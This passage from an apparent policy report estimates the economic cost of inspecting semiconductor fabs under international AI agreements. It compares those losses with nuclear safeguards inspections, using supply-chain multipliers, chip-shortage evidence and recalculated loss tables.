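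The main danger in a well-planned inspection is that something goes wrong. In February 2022 Western Digital lost at least 6.5 exabytes of flash to contaminated material at Yokkaichi and a sister plant, slightly more than it lost in the 2019 power cut, even though nobody had shut the plants down (Western Digital 2022). The contamination came from a material used in production, not from visitors, but it shows how much output contamination in a clean room can destroy. Operators would have good reason to be strict about what inspectors bring in and touch.

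### A range for each kind of stop

The cases support rough ranges for *d*, counted per inspection and as a share of the inspected fab's output.

| Kind of stop | Effective days lost |
|---|---|
| No stop: inspectors work while the fab runs | 0 |
| Planned one-day stop of a tenth to a half of the fab | 0.2 to 4 |
| Planned one-day stop of the whole fab, with power and air on | 2 to 8 |
| Sudden stop of the whole fab | 2 to 45 |

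The low estimate for a planned full stop is the day of the inspection plus the 0.7 days that TSMC lost after the 2024 earthquake. The high estimate instead adds a week for the restart, as in the *Statesman* report, which is probably too pessimistic for a fab that never loses power. Both estimates assume that no wafers are ruined. The range for a partial stop applies the same restart losses to part of the fab, and it falls towards zero if the machines were going to be idle anyway. The losses at Pyeongtaek and Yokkaichi set the two ends of the range for a sudden stop.

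A longer inspection adds its extra days to *t* and perhaps lengthens the restart too. A fab stopped for the 14 days of a large nuclear inventory check could easily lose as much as Austin did.

Each of these days is worth a lot to the largest companies. TSMC (2026) reported sales of $35.9 billion for the first quarter of 2026, or about $400 million a day. That is more than all the world's nuclear reactors would earn in a day at American wholesale prices.

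## What inspectors would do in chip factories and how much output they would touch

Inspectors could make most of the checks in published proposals while a fab keeps running. A fab's stock consists of separate wafers in labelled containers, so it is easier to count than a fuel plant's, and nobody has to clean out the production lines to measure it.

### Checks on production

Baker worked out what inspectors might do by listing the ways a state could secretly get AI chips. He wanted to show that methods with precedents in nuclear arms control could work, but he wasn't recommending the resulting inspections as policy.

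A state could declare its machines honestly but report fewer chips than they make. To catch this, inspectors would put counting instruments on the machines or their power supply, compare the fab's purchases of materials with its reported output, and check everything that leaves the site. A state could also put undeclared machines in a declared fab, so inspectors would search the building, compare it with the declared layout and look for hidden rooms. To find a secret fab, they would rely on satellites, suppliers' sales records and visits to suspicious sites.

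*Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests cruder checks that need less access. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Inspectors could work out a fab's maximum output by counting these machines or measuring the fab's floor area. They could also take sample chips midway through production to check for any features that an agreement requires. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds interviews and whistleblower programmes as ways to test claims about production.

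Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that six include some tracking of chip production, while only three include inspections of chip factories. One of the eight, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, includes tracking but no factory inspections.

The proposals mostly leave open which measures would interrupt production. The answers in the last column follow from how each measure works.

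| Measure | What inspectors learn | Does production stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Records and purchase audits | Whether materials bought match chips reported | No |
| Counting finished wafers and chips | How many leave the line | No, though goods may have to wait |
| Cameras | Whether anyone moves chips or machines secretly | No, once the cameras are in place |
| Monitoring at the gates | Whether undeclared chips leave or machines arrive | No |
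| Instruments on machines or their power supply | How much the machines process | Perhaps briefly, during installation |
| Checks of the building's layout | Whether there are hidden rooms or extra machines | Normally no |
| Samples taken midway through production | Whether chips have the required features | No, but the fab may lose the samples |
| Inspection of the machines themselves | Whether they build the required features into chips | Yes, for the machine under inspection |

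Holding finished chips for inspection costs much less than stopping production. Baker suggests that data centres and stores hold chips for a minimum period before shipping them, so that inspectors have a chance to see them. A company with TSMC's sales of about $400 million a day would tie up $400 million of goods if it held its finished chips for one day. At 5% interest, that would cost $20 million a year, a twentieth of the sales it would lose by stopping for one day.

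Installing instruments could reduce output more, but only once. If fitting instruments to each lithography machine takes a day, and these machines are the bottleneck, the fab loses a day of production. Spread over ten years, that is a tenth of a day a year. The loss could be smaller if technicians do the work during maintenance, or if an instrument on the power supply is accurate enough.

Samples cost almost nothing in output. A fab that finishes 3,000 wafers a day and gives up 25 of them loses 0.008 effective days.

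The search for undeclared machines could disrupt production more. Baker models it on searches of data centres, in which inspectors watch the exits so that nobody can move chips into a room they have already checked. If inspectors held up everything that passed between rooms in a fab, the lines would soon run out of wafers. But they could let wafers through and still find an undeclared EUV machine, because it is about the size of a bus and the operator couldn't move it to another room during a visit.

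Inspectors could also examine the machines themselves to verify that they build the required features into chips from the start. Baker mentions this option only in a footnote, and warns that it might be much harder than checking finished chips, disrupt operations more and raise stronger concerns about secrets. Inspectors could probably get most of the same assurance by examining chips soon after production.

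None of these proposals seems to estimate how much output a fab would lose. Baker only points out that there are few fabs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* discusses privacy and sovereignty, but not lost production. Koopmanschap and Barten assess technical feasibility and leave out commercial problems. Scher and colleagues list costs to industry and financial markets among the downsides of their agreement.

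### How exact the count has to be

Audits of purchases are the least disruptive measure, but they are too imprecise to work alone. If each wafer yields 60 large AI chips, the 10,000 chips that Baker assumed for a serious violation would fit on 167 wafers. A fab that finishes 3,000 wafers a day makes about 1.1 million a year, so those 167 would be 0.015% of its annual output. If it normally scraps 2% of its wafers, it throws away about 22,000 a year, over 130 times as many as the violation would require.

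A dishonest operator could hide good wafers among the scrap or record good chips as failures. Inspectors would have to watch rejects being destroyed and chips being tested, and the testing may happen at another site. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore describe a system that follows every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility.

The 16-H100 limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues requires even more precision. At 60 chips to a wafer, one stolen wafer would be enough for three such clusters. To turn the wafer into working AI chips, the thief would also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data very quickly, and a factory to join the memory and the processor in one package. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC dominates this advanced packaging, and no alternative has a comparable scale or yield.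 Inspectors who miss a wafer at the fab would have another chance to catch it at the packaging plant.

If the numbers don't add up, inspectors may want to count everything in the building, as they do at a fuel plant. In principle they could do this without stopping production. A fab with 150,000 unfinished wafers, packed 24 to a container, has about 6,250 containers. Each passes along the transport tracks many times before its wafers are finished, so scanners on the tracks could read every container's label within days. The labels would prevent double counting, so the wafers could keep moving during the count. Inspectors would still have to open some containers, since a correct label doesn't prove that the right wafers are inside.

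### Stopping until tracking works

The draft by Scher and colleagues includes a clause that could cost far more than any of these checks: production of AI chips must halt at any facility where tracking isn't feasible or isn't in place. The length of the stoppage would then depend on how quickly somebody can install monitoring that the inspectors accept, not on how long an inspection takes.

What counts as acceptable makes a large difference. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, who all also worked on the draft agreement, rate measures by how ready the technology is. They rate surveillance and inspections of fabs as "medium", meaning that they would take significant effort to put into practice. They rate checks that new chips contain built-in control features as "low", meaning that no working prototypes exist.

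*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that one such feature, a secure processor attached to an AI chip, would probably take less than two years to design and test. A halt might last weeks or months if it ends once counters and cameras are running, but could last up to two years if it waits for new hardware.

The loss also depends on the number of installation teams and the order in which they work. Suppose three plants make all the world's AI processors in equal amounts, each stays shut until it is equipped, and one team needs 30 days per plant. The first plant is shut for 30 days, the second for 60 and the third for 90, so the industry loses 60 days of output. With three teams working at once, it loses 30. If the plants instead make 60%, 30% and 10% of the output, a single team loses 45 days of output by working from largest to smallest and 75 by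 working from smallest to largest.

Processors also need memory and packaging to be usable. If the logic fabs are ready after 30 days but the packaging plants take 90, no new AI chips reach customers until day 90. The fabs could stockpile unpackaged chips in the meantime, and packaging plants with spare capacity could process them later.

States could avoid most of this. Scher and colleagues describe reaching their agreement in stages, so states could install the monitoring before the clause applies. States could also let fabs keep running and hold the finished chips under seal until tracking works. A wafer spends about 50 days in the fab, so inspectors would have about seven weeks to set up at the exits before the first wafers started under the agreement came out. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a production halt as a worst case, and consider it unlikely because so few facilities need monitoring.

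A halt is the easiest option to verify, however, which matters if governments disagree about whether tracking is good enough. Barnett and colleagues rate the verified shutdown of a fab as "high" in readiness, above inspections of a working one, because satellites and electricity meters can confirm that a plant is off.

Barnett and colleagues also propose a worldwide moratorium on producing new AI chips. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include caps on production. Either policy would cut output for as long as it lasted, but that loss would come from the limit on production, not from inspecting factories to verify it.

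### Chip sales as a share of world output

The chip industry has become a much larger part of the world economy in the past year. On 1 December, World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), an industry body that compiles chip sales data, forecast total sales of $1.8032 trillion for 2026 (EconoTimes, *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027*, 2026). That is 1.4% of the gross world product of $128 trillion.

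Most of those sales have already happened. Sales were $702 billion in the first half of the year, according to WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026), and $517.7 billion in the third quarter, according to Chen's *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (2026). To meet the forecast, the industry needs to sell another $583 billion in the fourth quarter, 13% more than in the third.

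In 2025, sales were $795.6 billion, or 0.67% of GWP, according to WSTS (2026). Memory chips account for most of the forecast increase this year. Their sales were $230 billion in 2025, and the December forecast puts them at $1.02 trillion in 2026, as IT之家's *WSTS预测：2026年全球半导体市场规模达1.8万亿美元，2027年冲击2.6万亿美元* (2026) reports. Memory's share of GWP would rise from 0.19% to 0.80%, and the share of all other chips from 0.48% to 0.61%.

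Libnanews' *Semi-conducteurs : WSTS prévoit 2 600 milliards de dollars de ventes en 2027* (2026) attributes part of the increase in memory sales to higher prices, which complicates any estimate based on sales. If memory fabs make about as many wafers as last year, a lost day now costs them more than four times as much, although the world loses no more chips. Prices could also fall again, although WSTS currently expects the opposite and forecasts total chip sales of $2.6 trillion in 2027, equal to 2% of this year's world output.

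Forecasts are also an uncertain basis for the sector's share of GWP. In June, WSTS expected 2026 sales of $1.51 trillion, or 1.2% of GWP. Six months later, it raised that forecast by $292 billion. The increase equals 0.23% of GWP, which is at least as much as the wholesale value of all the world's nuclear electricity.

### How the rule's scope changes the share

An agreement on AI would have no reason to cover every chip, since most have little to do with training large models. WSTS puts sales of logic chips, which include most processors, at $464.5 billion this year, or 0.36% of GWP. Much of that comes from chips for phones and other devices.

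Advanced logic is a smaller category. TSMC makes almost all of it, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, so the company's revenue gives a rough idea of the category's size at the factory stage. TSMC's first-quarter sales of $35.9 billion correspond to $144 billion a year, or 0.11% of GWP. This figure is too high for advanced chips alone because it includes older production lines, but the company has probably grown since the first quarter.

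The number and price of finished AI chips give a rough estimate of yearly spending on them. If companies bought half of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips within the past year, at the H100's 2025 price of about $31,000, they spent about $316 billion, or 0.25% of GWP. The half is a guess, but a rapidly growing stock has to contain many new chips. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. At that pace, about two-thirds of it would be less than a year old, although part of the growth comes from faster chips rather than more of them.

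HBM is harder to separate from other memory. If it makes up 10% to 25% of memory sales, a range chosen only for illustration, its share of GWP is 0.08% to 0.20%.

The coverage column in the table shows each group's sales as a share of the whole chip industry's sales. Multiplying coverage by the sector share of 1.4% gives the group's share of GWP.

| What the inspections stop | Yearly sales | Coverage (*c*) | Share of GWP |
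|---|---|---|---|
| All fabs | $1.80 trillion | 1 | 1.4% |
| All memory production | $1.02 trillion | 0.57 | 0.80% |
| All logic production | $465 billion | 0.26 | 0.36% |
| AI chips only, at the finished price | $316 billion | 0.18 | 0.25% |
| HBM only | $102 billion to $255 billion | 0.06 to 0.14 | 0.08% to 0.20% |
| All of TSMC, at the price it charges | $144 billion | 0.08 | 0.11% |

The rows overlap, so they don't add up.

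How much output a rule for "leading-edge fabs" would cover depends heavily on how it treats memory. If the rule covers only advanced logic, the share is at most about 0.11%. If it also stops every plant owned by the three HBM makers, the share could rise to 0.9%, since those companies also make most of the world's other memory. HBM starts out as ordinary memory wafers, so shutting down the whole building would also stop production of memory for phones and laptops.

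Stopping only the lines that make AI chips avoids some of the disruption. This works best for checks on finished goods, because AI chips are easy to recognise by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and the circuits they devote to AI calculations. It works less well inside a fab, where one lithography machine may print AI processors and phone chips on the same day, so stopping it halts both. A rule that applies only to AI chips could therefore affect as much production as a rule for all advanced chips.

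### A few plants with a lot of output each

Koopmanschap and Barten think monitoring is feasible because so few companies make the key equipment and chips. One company makes the EUV machines, one makes nearly all advanced logic chips, and three (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make HBM. Koopmanschap and Barten also think covert fabs can't currently make frontier AI chips, because the plants needed are too large and complex to build in secret.

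The number of plants is also small. Barnett and colleagues say that dozens of highly advanced plants make the chips that matter for AI. Baker found that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the Chinese company SMIC each reported fewer than 20 modern plants, so the four had fewer than 80 in total. In 2025, most AI processors came from one family of TSMC processes that probably only two or three plants could run.

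With so few sites, inspectors could stay at each one permanently. The START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union provided for continuous monitoring of certain facilities. If 20 inspectors worked at each of 80 fabs, at an assumed cost of $250,000 a year per person, the total would be $400 million a year, about as much as TSMC sells in a day.

The small number of chip factories also makes any stoppage expensive. If three equal factories make all the world's AI processors, each accounts for a third of the output, while the average one of 440 reactors accounts for 0.23% of nuclear output. Stopping one factory for a day would therefore interrupt as large a share of its industry's output as stopping 147 reactors. Inspectors would also have to visit all three factories, whereas nuclear inspectors can pick some sites at random and leave the rest alone for a while. A mistake at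 any one factory could affect a third of the world's supply of AI processors.

Concentration doesn't by itself raise the total loss from routine inspections. If every plant stops for one day a year, the industry loses one day of output whether it has three plants or 300. But concentration makes it cheaper to avoid the stop. Suppose the scanners and instruments that let a fab keep running cost $50 million per site. Equipping three plants would cost $150 million and equipping 300 would cost $15 billion, yet both would save the same amount of production. The case for permanent monitoring is therefore much stronger in a concentrated industry, and so is the case against inspections that require opening the machines.

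If inspectors can't avoid stopping production, they would at least have to inspect the factories one at a time. Stopping two of the three at once would leave every buyer of AI processors dependent on the third.

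## When the loss is larger or smaller than the industry's own lost sales

Baker in effect sets the knock-on factor, *k*, at 1, so the world's loss equals the stopped industry's lost sales. A well-known theorem in economics makes this a reasonable starting point. But stocks and catch-up production can bring *k* below 1, and it can rise far above 1 if customers have to stop work too.

### Hulten's theorem

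The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that a small fall in one producer's productivity lowers a country's output by that fall multiplied by the producer's sales as a share of GDP. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, write the theorem in roughly this form:

change in log *Y* = sum over all producers of λ × (change in log *A*)

- *Y* is the economy's total output.
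- *A* is a producer's productivity, meaning how much it makes from given inputs.
- λ is the producer's sales divided by GDP, the same quantity as the sector share *s*.

For small changes, a change in the log is almost the same as a percentage change.

A stopped plant has low productivity in this sense because it still has all its staff and machines but produces nothing. If the whole chip industry stops for one day, its productivity over the year falls by 1/365, or 0.27%. The industry's sales are 1.4% of GWP this year, so the loss is 0.014 × 0.27%, or about 0.004% of GWP. That is $4.9 billion, the same as the industry's own lost sales, so *k* is exactly 1.

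The reasoning behind the theorem is that buyers give up their least valuable purchases first. In a well-functioning market, the last chip sold is worth about its price to its buyer, so losing it costs the economy about that much.

The theorem holds only under two conditions. The first is that markets are efficient, so that prices reflect what goods cost to make and what they are worth to buyers. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) proves that the theorem generally fails if firms have incomplete information and borrowing is costly in even one sector. An industry with a small share of sales can then have a large effect on people's welfare.

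The theorem also requires the shock to be small. Stopping an entire industry for one day is a 0.27% shock over a year but a 100% shock on the day itself, and which figure matters depends on whether buyers can store the product. Baqaee and Farhi point out that their model can treat goods from different periods as different goods. That suits electricity, because power on Wednesday is no use to somebody who needed it on Tuesday. A chip made on Wednesday is nearly as good as one made on Tuesday, so for a short stop the theorem should work better for chips than for electricity.

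### Large shocks to goods that are hard to replace

Electricity and the retailer Walmart each had sales of roughly 4% of US GDP when Baqaee and Farhi wrote, so Hulten's theorem implies that losing a given fraction of either would reduce output by the same amount. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, mocked this reasoning in a 2013 speech that Elliott and Jackson (2025) quote in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*. He said that if 80% of the electricity disappeared, some economists would calculate a loss of about 3% of output, even though there obviously wouldn't be much of an economy left.

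When a good is hard to replace, its price rises by proportionally more than its quantity falls, so buyers spend a growing share of their income on it. Each further unit lost then costs the economy more than the one before. To correct for this, Baqaee and Farhi approximate the total loss by multiplying the shock by the average of the good's sales share before and after the shock, instead of by the share before.

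They apply this to the oil crises of the 1970s. Between 1973 and 1980, world oil production fell about 13% below its trend. Spending on crude oil was 1.8% of world GDP in 1972, so Hulten's theorem gives a loss of 1.8% × 13%, or 0.23% of world output. By 1979 the share had risen to 7.6%. Using the average of the two shares, 4.7%, gives a loss of 0.61%.

In this report's terms, *k* was 4.7/1.8, or 2.6. Baqaee and Farhi acknowledge that the 13% is debatable, but it cancels out of the ratio. However, the calculation attributes the whole rise in oil's share to the shortage, and the crisis lasted for years, much longer than any inspection.

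Baqaee and Farhi find that the correction usually makes the damage from a shock to an industry larger and the damage from a shock to one firm smaller. This is because different industries' products tend to be needed together, while firms within an industry make products that can replace each other. Stopping all fabs at once is a shock to the industry, and stopping one while its competitors keep running is a shock to a single firm.

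Elliott and Jackson calculate how large the loss could be before anyone has time to adjust. They take a chip market of $500 billion and about $5 trillion of final goods that have chips somewhere in their supply chain. If chip makers' productivity falls by 5% and everyone can adapt, chips become about 5% more expensive, which costs $25 billion. If instead 5% of chips are suddenly missing and nobody can adapt, 5% of the final goods are missing, which costs $250 billion. So *k* is 1 in the long run and 10 in the short run.

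The short-run figure is an upper bound. The loss is smaller if manufacturers buy the same part from several suppliers or can make the product some other way, and over time rising prices direct the remaining chips to their most valuable uses. But losses do spread through supply chains. According to research that Elliott and Jackson cite, damage within the areas hit by Japan's 2011 earthquake reduced the country's growth by less than 0.1 percentage points. Including suppliers and customers elsewhere, the loss was 0.47 points, and it faded only slowly over the following year.

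### Electricity

Hardly anyone stores electricity, and a reactor that normally runs at full power can't make up lost output later, even with staff overtime. When one reactor stops, *k* is still close to 1, because other power stations replace its output at about the market price.

When nobody can replace the lost power, losses can be recovered only if customers postpone what they were doing. A nationwide blackout in Chile on 25 February 2025 began at 3:16 in the afternoon, and most customers had power again around midnight. *Zero Energy Day* (Gonzales, Ito and Reguant, 2026) compares daily card payments and tax records with the same weeks of earlier years to measure how much activity was postponed. Transactions were about 35% lower that day, and nearly half of the loss was recovered over the next four days. Shops selling durable goods recovered well, but businesses selling perishable or time-sensitive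 things did not.

Gonzales and colleagues put the loss from 32,200 MWh of missing electricity at $70 million before counting the recovery and $36 million after, or $2,170 and $1,118 per MWh. The lower figure is about 12 to 23 times the 2025 wholesale price of electricity in the large markets, which was $48 to $95 per MWh. Both figures are well below the $4,100 per MWh obtained by dividing world output by electricity use. However, the estimates rely on card payments, which measure spending rather than value added and miss most activity in mines and large factories, so the true cost was probably higher.

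Longer blackouts bring other costs. RMI, a US energy research group, notes that losses can jump after a critical period, such as the four to eight hours after which chilled food spoils. A simulation by researchers at the USC Price School estimated that a two-week outage in greater Chicago would cost the region up to $17.1 billion in output. More than 70% of that loss came from measures that people and businesses take to cope, rather than directly from the blackout.

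An inspection needn't cause a blackout if reactors stop in turn. If a whole fleet stops at once, *k* depends mostly on how much of the missing power goes unreplaced. Suppose a tenth goes unreplaced and that tenth costs 12 to 23 times its market price, as in Chile, while the rest costs its usual price. Then *k* is between 2.1 (0.9 + 0.1 × 12) and 3.2 (0.9 + 0.1 × 23). If gas is scarce, as it was during France's shutdowns in 2022, replacement power also costs more and *k* rises further.

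### Stocks, spare capacity and queues for chips

Chips are small and keep well, so customers can hold weeks of supply, but the amount they actually hold varies a lot. *Chip armageddon reveals how terrifyingly fragile the U.S. supply chain actually is* (Leonhardt, 2022) covers a US Commerce Department survey in which the typical stock fell from 40 days in 2019 to less than five in 2021. Customers with 40 days of supply would barely notice a two-week stop, while those with five would start running out in the first week.

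The stock has to last until the fab has made up the lost output. If the fab normally uses a fraction *u* of its capacity and then runs at full capacity, recovering *d* lost days takes *d* × *u*/(1 − *u*) days. A fab that normally runs at 75% of capacity recovers a two-week loss in six weeks, while one at 95% needs nearly nine months. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Semiconductor Data Confirms Urgent Need* describes existing plants as running at maximum utilisation during the shortage, so they had no spare capacity for catching up. Overtime can't add much in a fab that already runs day and night, though it can help a customer's assembly plant catch up once the chips arrive.

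When a fab with a long queue of orders stops for a day, its loss looks smaller than it is. Customers who have already waited months will wait another day, so the company keeps their orders. But a fab already running at full capacity cannot make up the lost production, so everyone in the queue receives their chips a day later until the industry adds capacity or demand falls. According to S&P Global Mobility, which forecasts car production, carmakers waited three to four months for chips before the pandemic and a year or longer in 2021 and 2022.

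Long delays can also reduce sales to final customers. S&P Global Mobility (2022) warned that the longer the supply squeeze lasted, the more demand for cars would disappear instead of being postponed. A buyer whose car is two weeks late will normally still buy it, but after a year some buyers have repaired their old car and no longer need a new one.

### The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022

Cars provide the best evidence of what happens when chips run out. S&P Global Mobility estimates that a lack of chips cut vehicle production by more than 9.5 million in 2021, another 3 million in 2022 and about 524,000 in the first half of 2023. It reached these figures by comparing manufacturers' announcements with its own estimates of what they had planned to build. The 2021 loss is about a tenth of the roughly 88 million vehicles built in 2019. The firm saw little chance that manufacturers would make up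 the lost production.

The most widely quoted dollar figure is from a forecast made during the shortage. AlixPartners' *Shortages related to semiconductors to cost the auto industry $210 billion* (2021) put the year's losses at 7.7 million vehicles, nearly double the consultancy's May estimate. The $210 billion works out to about $27,000 per vehicle. The average car in 2020 contained about $500 worth of chips, so every dollar of missing chips held up about $55 of car sales. The ratio could be higher for a car missing only one cheap part.

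The economy lost less than $55, though. The sales figure includes steel, tyres and other parts that suppliers could sell later. Carmakers also put their scarce chips in the models with the highest margins and charged more, and some made larger profits. The Cleveland Fed (2021) found that the shortage held back US car production while new-car prices rose. Higher prices hurt buyers, but much of the extra money went to sellers.

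Stockpiles also delayed the damage. In September 2021 an AlixPartners director told The Japan Times (2021) that carmakers had used theirs up and that sales would now begin to suffer.

Estimates for the wider economy are much weaker. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Analysis for CHIPS Act and BIA Briefing* states that the shortage reduced US GDP by $240 billion in 2021, or about 1%. The same page cites an AlixPartners projection that the shortage would cut growth by 1%, so the two are probably the same estimate. The page also presents the forecast of 7.7 million cars as the actual outcome, and it cites Deloitte for more than $500 billion in lost revenue worldwide. The $240 billion looks too high, because if both totals were right, the United States, with about a quarter of the world economy, would have lost value added equal to almost half of the world's lost sales.

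The shortage doesn't give a direct value for *k*, because it came mainly from a surge in demand and there were few lost chip sales to divide the damage by. The Commerce Department found that demand for chips was up to 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019, without a matching increase in supply. The shortage is good evidence of how much output depends on a chip and how long stocks last, but it is a poor model of a factory that stops for a known number of days.

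A dispute in 2025 comes closer to such a stop. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, and China responded by blocking exports from the company's Chinese plants. Nexperia earns only about 5% of the revenue from one class of basic car components, although S&P Global (2025) notes that it makes a much larger share of the parts. By the end of October, Honda had halved output at its Canadian factory and shut its Mexican one, Transport Topics reports.

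Other carmakers lost much less than Honda from the same interruption. Volkswagen avoided shutdowns by buying from another supplier, and Nissan had enough chips to last into the first week of November, according to Mexico Business News' *Honda Halts Mexico Production After Losing Nexperia Chip Supply*. Honda was also looking for replacements, but it had to validate them technically before using them. Tom's Hardware's *Honda to temporarily shut down factories in China and Japan* describes further stoppages in late December and early January, more than two months after the first ones.

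### Estimates for the loss of Taiwan's chips

The largest published figures come from studies of a conflict over Taiwan, and most of them combine the loss of chips with other damage. In February, Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimated that a war between the United States and China over the island would lower world output by 9.6%, or $10.6 trillion, in its first year, and that a year-long blockade would lower it by 5.3%. In June, *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026) reported the group's newer figure for a war, a little over 8%.

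The war figure is no use for estimating *k* because it includes a complete end to US-Chinese trade, closed ports, a 40% fall in Taiwan's output and a shock to financial markets as large as the one after Russia invaded Ukraine. China would also stop exporting its own chips. The blockade figure is more useful because, according to Bloomberg Economics, it comes largely from the loss of chips and to a lesser extent from trade tensions, which the model represents as tariffs.

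Bloomberg Economics began with the industries that use chips directly, such as electronics, machinery and vehicles. They produce almost $6 trillion of value added, or 5.3% of the world total. Without Taiwan, the world would lose 62% of its capacity for cutting-edge logic chips and 31% of its capacity for less advanced ones. The model assumes that output falls in line with the supply of chips, so production of advanced electronics drops by 60% and production of cars and home electronics by 30%. It then traces the effects on other industries, such as metal producers that sell to carmakers.

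These numbers give rough limits for the chip effect. If chip-using industries lose 30% to 60% of their output, the direct loss is 1.6% to 3.2% of world output, and the effects on their suppliers add to it. If chips account for more than half of the blockade's total cost, as "largely" suggests, the chip loss is 2.7% to 5.3% of world output, or about $2.9 trillion to $5.8 trillion. TSMC's current sales of $144 billion a year are most of what Taiwan's chip factories earn, so *k* would be roughly 20 to 40.

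The Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* cites a lower, conservative estimate from the Rhodium Group, a research firm, that a year-long blockade would cost chip-using industries about $1.6 trillion. Dividing that by TSMC's current sales gives a *k* of 11. The Stimson Center also puts Taiwan's share of advanced logic chips at 92%, using a different definition from Bloomberg Economics. If output fell in proportion to supply, that share would make the loss in advanced electronics about 50% larger.

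These ratios look higher than Elliott and Jackson's 10 partly because TSMC's sales cover only the fab's work, while their figure uses sales of finished chips. The ratio also depends on the year. The $6 trillion is 3.3 times this year's forecast chip sales of $1.8 trillion and 7.5 times last year's $796 billion. Chip prices have risen, but the world's factories are no less dependent on chips. In the formula, *s* and *k* have to come from the same year and the same stage of production, or their product will be wrong by a factor of two or more.

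Dividing the blockade's cost by 365 would also give a misleading daily cost. Bloomberg Economics expects chip inventories to run out within weeks, so the first days would cost little and the later ones a lot. In a long shortage, the remaining chips might not go where they are worth most. Leonard describes an exercise in which European officials were confident they could cope if Taiwan's chip exports halved, until the Taiwanese and American delegates told them the United States would get all the remaining chips.

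### How *k* changes with length and coverage

A simple formula combines stocks with the damage to customers. Let *S* be the number of days that customers' stocks last and *V* the value of final goods that depend on each dollar of chips. If all the plants that make a chip stop, nobody finds a substitute and the plants never catch up, then for a loss of *d* days longer than *S*:

*k* = *S*/*d* + *V* × (1 − *S*/*d*)

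For the first *S* days, the world loses only the chips it takes out of storage. After that, it loses the goods the chips would have gone into. If *d* is shorter than *S*, *k* is 1. The table uses values of *V* from 3.3 to 10.

| Effective days lost | *k* with 40 days of stock | *k* with 5 days of stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 | 1 | 2.5 to 6.8 |
| 90 | 2.3 to 6.0 | 3.2 to 9.5 |

The stock levels come from the Commerce Department's survey, and the values of *V* come from Elliott and Jackson and from Bloomberg Economics. The rule that customers stop in exact proportion to the missing chips is an assumption, and Volkswagen's experience with Nexperia suggests that it overstates how much they stop. Catch-up production would lower every figure in the table.

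The next table extends this to partial coverage and to nuclear plants. Most of its ranges are judgements.

| What stops | One day | Two weeks | Three months | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor at a time | About 1 | About 1 | About 1 | Evidence from electricity prices for a day; judgement for longer stops |
| A whole reactor fleet | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 5 | Evidence from Chile on the cost of missing power; judgement on how much goes unreplaced |
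| Nuclear fuel plants, in turn | 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 | 1 to 3 | Judgement |
| Chip plants whose competitors keep running | 0.2 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 2 | Judgement, from spare capacity and Nexperia |
| Every plant that makes a type of chip | 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 7 | 2 to 10 | Evidence on stocks and dependence; judgement on how customers respond |

For a reactor fleet, the upper figures assume that up to a tenth of the power goes unreplaced, or up to a fifth in a three-month stop, which is more likely to include very hot or cold weather. The figures for short stops at fuel plants are low because reactors refuel so rarely.

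For AI processors, *k* probably belongs near the bottom of the chip ranges. A missing microcontroller holds up a whole car, but AI chips work for years, and the ones already in data centres keep running when the fab stops. If half of the world's frontier AI chips are less than a year old, a one-day halt leaves the stock 0.14% smaller than it would have been, and a three-month halt leaves it about 12% smaller. New data centres would stand partly empty in the meantime, and nobody seems to have estimated what that would cost. Memory belongs nearer the top if inspections stop whole plants, since phone and laptop factories need ordinary memory every day.

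## The estimate recalculated for different shutdown lengths and coverage

Before rounding, Baker's nuclear figure of 0.4% × 2/365 is 0.0022% of GWP, or $2.8 billion in this year's world economy of $128 trillion.

The loss is proportional to the number of days. A seven-day shutdown, the low end of the range he quotes for checking a large inventory, would cost 0.0077%, and a fourteen-day shutdown would cost 0.015%. Both figures assume that every reactor in the world shuts down for as long as inspectors would spend at a large fuel plant, which doesn't happen.

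### Nuclear plants with corrected inputs

At wholesale electricity prices, the sector share falls to between 0.11% and 0.22%, so the two-day loss falls to between 0.0006% and 0.0012%.

A second correction is to apply the formula to each kind of plant separately and add up the results. This is safer because multiplying an average number of days by the whole industry's sales gives the wrong answer when the plants that stop longest sell the least. Reactors lose no days, so they add nothing to the total. That leaves the plants that enrich uranium and make fuel. Their sales are 0.011% to 0.022% of GWP, assuming they equal a tenth of the value of nuclear electricity.

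| What stops | Sector share | Days lost | Loss as a share of GWP | Loss in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All facilities, Baker's share | 0.4% | 2 | 0.0022% | $2.8 billion |
| | | 7 | 0.0077% | $9.8 billion |
| | | 14 | 0.015% | $20 billion |
| All facilities, wholesale prices | 0.11% to 0.22% | 2 | 0.0006% to 0.0012% | $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion |
| | | 7 | 0.002% to 0.004% | $2.5 billion to $4.9 billion |
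| | | 14 | 0.004% to 0.008% | $5 billion to $10 billion |
| Enrichment and fuel plants only | 0.011% to 0.022% | 2 | 0.00006% to 0.00012% | $70 million to $140 million |
| | | 10 | 0.0003% to 0.0006% | $360 million to $700 million |

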